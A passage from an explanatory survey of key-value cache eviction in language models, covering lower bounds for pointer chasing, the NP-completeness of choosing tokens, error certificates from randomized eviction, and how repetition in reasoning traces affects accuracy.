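A controller that uses what it has already read can do much better. It still has to guess what to put in its first cache, which contains the right entry with probability $s/n$. Once read, that entry identifies the next one, which the controller can then put in the next cache. Its best chance of success is therefore exactly $s/n$, or 50% in the example, however long the chain is.

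Xiao Wang argues that this gap explains why rules based on attention beat blind ones on reasoning tasks, as Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues reported. But the model in the proof lets the controller bring in any entry it can name, even one that was not in the previous cache, which is impossible with permanent eviction. If each cache could contain only entries from the one before, the whole chain would have to be in the first cache, which the controller chose blindly, so the 7.5% bound would apply to this controller too. The advantage therefore applies to systems that keep the full cache somewhere and read part of it. However, a real eviction rule can examine each token before deciding whether to drop it, an advantage the proof leaves out.

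A model also needs at least $(k-1)/s$ layers to follow a chain of $k$ links in a single pass, because each layer can add at most $s$ entries to the information behind the answer. With a cache of 100, a chain of 1,000 links needs at least ten layers. With a cache of 4,096 tokens, the bound is trivial for any chain of ordinary length. Xiao Wang conjectures a stronger bound, but it would exceed this one only for very narrow or low-precision models. A reasoning model can also spread the work over many passes by writing down each lookup, but each link must still be in the cache when the model reaches it.

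### Choosing the best tokens is computationally hard

Knowing the future makes ordinary caching easy, but choosing what to keep in an attention cache would still be hard. In *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction*, Geh, Israel and colleagues (2026) consider a system that already has the query and all the keys and values. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some subset of the cache, of a given size, would produce nearly the same attention output as the full cache. Checking a proposed subset is quick, but a fast method that worked in every case could also be used to solve every other problem in the class NP quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

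The proof turns a known hard problem, Partition, into an eviction problem. The task in Partition is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups of equal size and equal sum. Geh and colleagues make each number the value of one token, give all the tokens identical keys, and require the system to keep exactly half of them with no error in the output. Identical keys make the attention weights equal, so the output is the average of the values. The kept half has the same average as the full list only if its sum equals that of the evicted half.

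Suppose four tokens have equal attention weights and the values 2, 3, 7 and 8, which average 5. Keeping 2 and 8 preserves the average, while keeping 7 and 8 changes it to 7.5. Ranking the tokens by attention gives no reason to prefer either pair, because the change in the average depends on how the kept values combine. With four tokens, trying every pair is easy, but there are about 10²⁹ ways to keep half of 100 tokens.

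This result is about exact solutions in the worst case. It doesn't show that good approximations are hard to find, and the instances in the proof are artificial. Partition is easy when the numbers are small. But Geh and colleagues point out that real eviction is harder in one respect, because the kept tokens have to serve future queries as well as the current one.

One remedy is to estimate the attention output, which is a weighted average, from a random sample of tokens. The system draws tokens $m$ times from a chosen distribution, evicts those it never drew, and reweights the rest to correct for how likely it was to draw them. The bias and mean squared error of the estimate are at most on the order of $1/m$, whereas the bias from always keeping the top-scoring tokens has no upper limit. In tests with two small models on prompts rather than reasoning traces, sampling worked best at low to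 moderate compression. At extreme compression, the reweighting could increase the error because there were so few samples.

### The damage can't be measured from what remains

With many eviction rules, a system can't reliably detect a harmful eviction afterwards and recompute what it lost. Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove this in *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* for deterministic rules that choose tokens without using their value vectors, including H2O and SnapKV.

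The proof changes only the evicted values. Suppose the kept tokens produce an output of 5, and the evicted ones would have received 20% of the attention. If the evicted values averaged 5, the full cache would also have produced 5, and the error is zero. If they averaged 105, the full cache would have produced 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 105 = 25, and the error is 20. The rule doesn't use the values, so it evicts the same tokens and leaves the same cache in both cases. Any estimate based on that cache is therefore the same in both cases and badly wrong in at least one.

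Letting the rule use the length of each value vector doesn't solve the problem, because rotating an evicted vector changes the output but not the length. The proof assumes that values can be anything, but real values have a limited range. To see how much this matters, Xie and Alanwar shuffled the evicted values in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across six shuffles, the true error ranged from 0.014 to 0.898, while every statistic of the remaining cache stayed the same.

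Random eviction changes the result if the system records the odds. In Xie and Alanwar's method, the system always keeps the highest-scoring, first and most recent tokens, and keeps each other token $i$ with a known probability $\pi_i$. If $a_i$ is the token's attention weight before normalisation and $v_i$ its value, the corrected output is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\text{kept}} (a_i/\pi_i)\, v_i}{\sum_{i\,\text{kept}} a_i/\pi_i}$$

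A token that had a 25% chance of staying in the cache counts four times, because it also represents about three similar tokens that were dropped. The remaining tokens are now a proper sample, like survey respondents, and the differences among them indicate the likely size of the error. The earlier proof no longer works because every token had some chance of staying in the cache, so changing the values would also change what the system is likely to observe.

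The resulting error bound, called a certificate, was designed to hold 90% of the time. It held in about 97% of 12,096 tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it was typically about three times the true error. Random Attention also evicts with known probabilities, so it could in principle support a similar estimate, but it doesn't apply the correction.

A certificate measures error in the attention output for the current query, not whether the answer is wrong. Xie and Alanwar used it in thirty-turn conversations to decide when to retrieve the original text. With 10% of the cache, the system answered 97% of recall questions correctly, compared with 9% for top-scoring eviction, but it retrieved text for nearly every question. With 30% of the cache, most answers without retrieval were still wrong, yet the certificate flagged only about a fifth of the failures. The needed fact was often missing even though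 the estimated error was small. The system can calculate the certificate only when a later query arrives, so the method also gives no advance warning.

### Repetition and real traces

These worst cases don't predict average accuracy, because real reasoning traces aren't written to defeat an eviction rule. Pointer chasing is especially severe because each link appears only once. If each copy of a link had an independent 50% chance of surviving, the chance of keeping at least one copy of all four links would be 6% with one copy of each, 59% with three and 88% with five. Xiao Wang acknowledges that real reasoning has structure that allows more compression than the bounds suggest.

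Repetition can also make an error in the attention output matter less than its size suggests. In Xie and Alanwar's tests on prompts, with 25% of the cache kept, the median relative error was 0.24 with uniform random sampling and 0.04 when the top-scoring tokens were kept. On the more repetitive reasoning traces that Wang and colleagues tested, random eviction had no such disadvantage in accuracy once the question was protected from eviction.

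The bounds matter more when later steps depend on facts that the trace doesn't repeat, like the passcode that random eviction never recovered. *StepKV* (2026) grouped agent tasks by number of reasoning steps and found lower accuracy on tasks with more steps, especially with small budgets. It attributes this to later decisions depending on earlier evidence. Tasks with more steps may also be harder in other ways, but the larger drop at small budgets fits *StepKV*'s explanation.

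Xie and Alanwar also measured how much it helps to have the question before evicting anything. On documents of about 16,000 tokens, with a quarter of the cache, eviction spoiled 6.2% of the answers that were correct with the full cache when the question was available first. When the question arrived only after eviction, it spoiled 40% to 58% on the same tasks. A reasoning model is between these two cases, because the original question is available from the start but the intermediate results that the model will look up later are not yet known.
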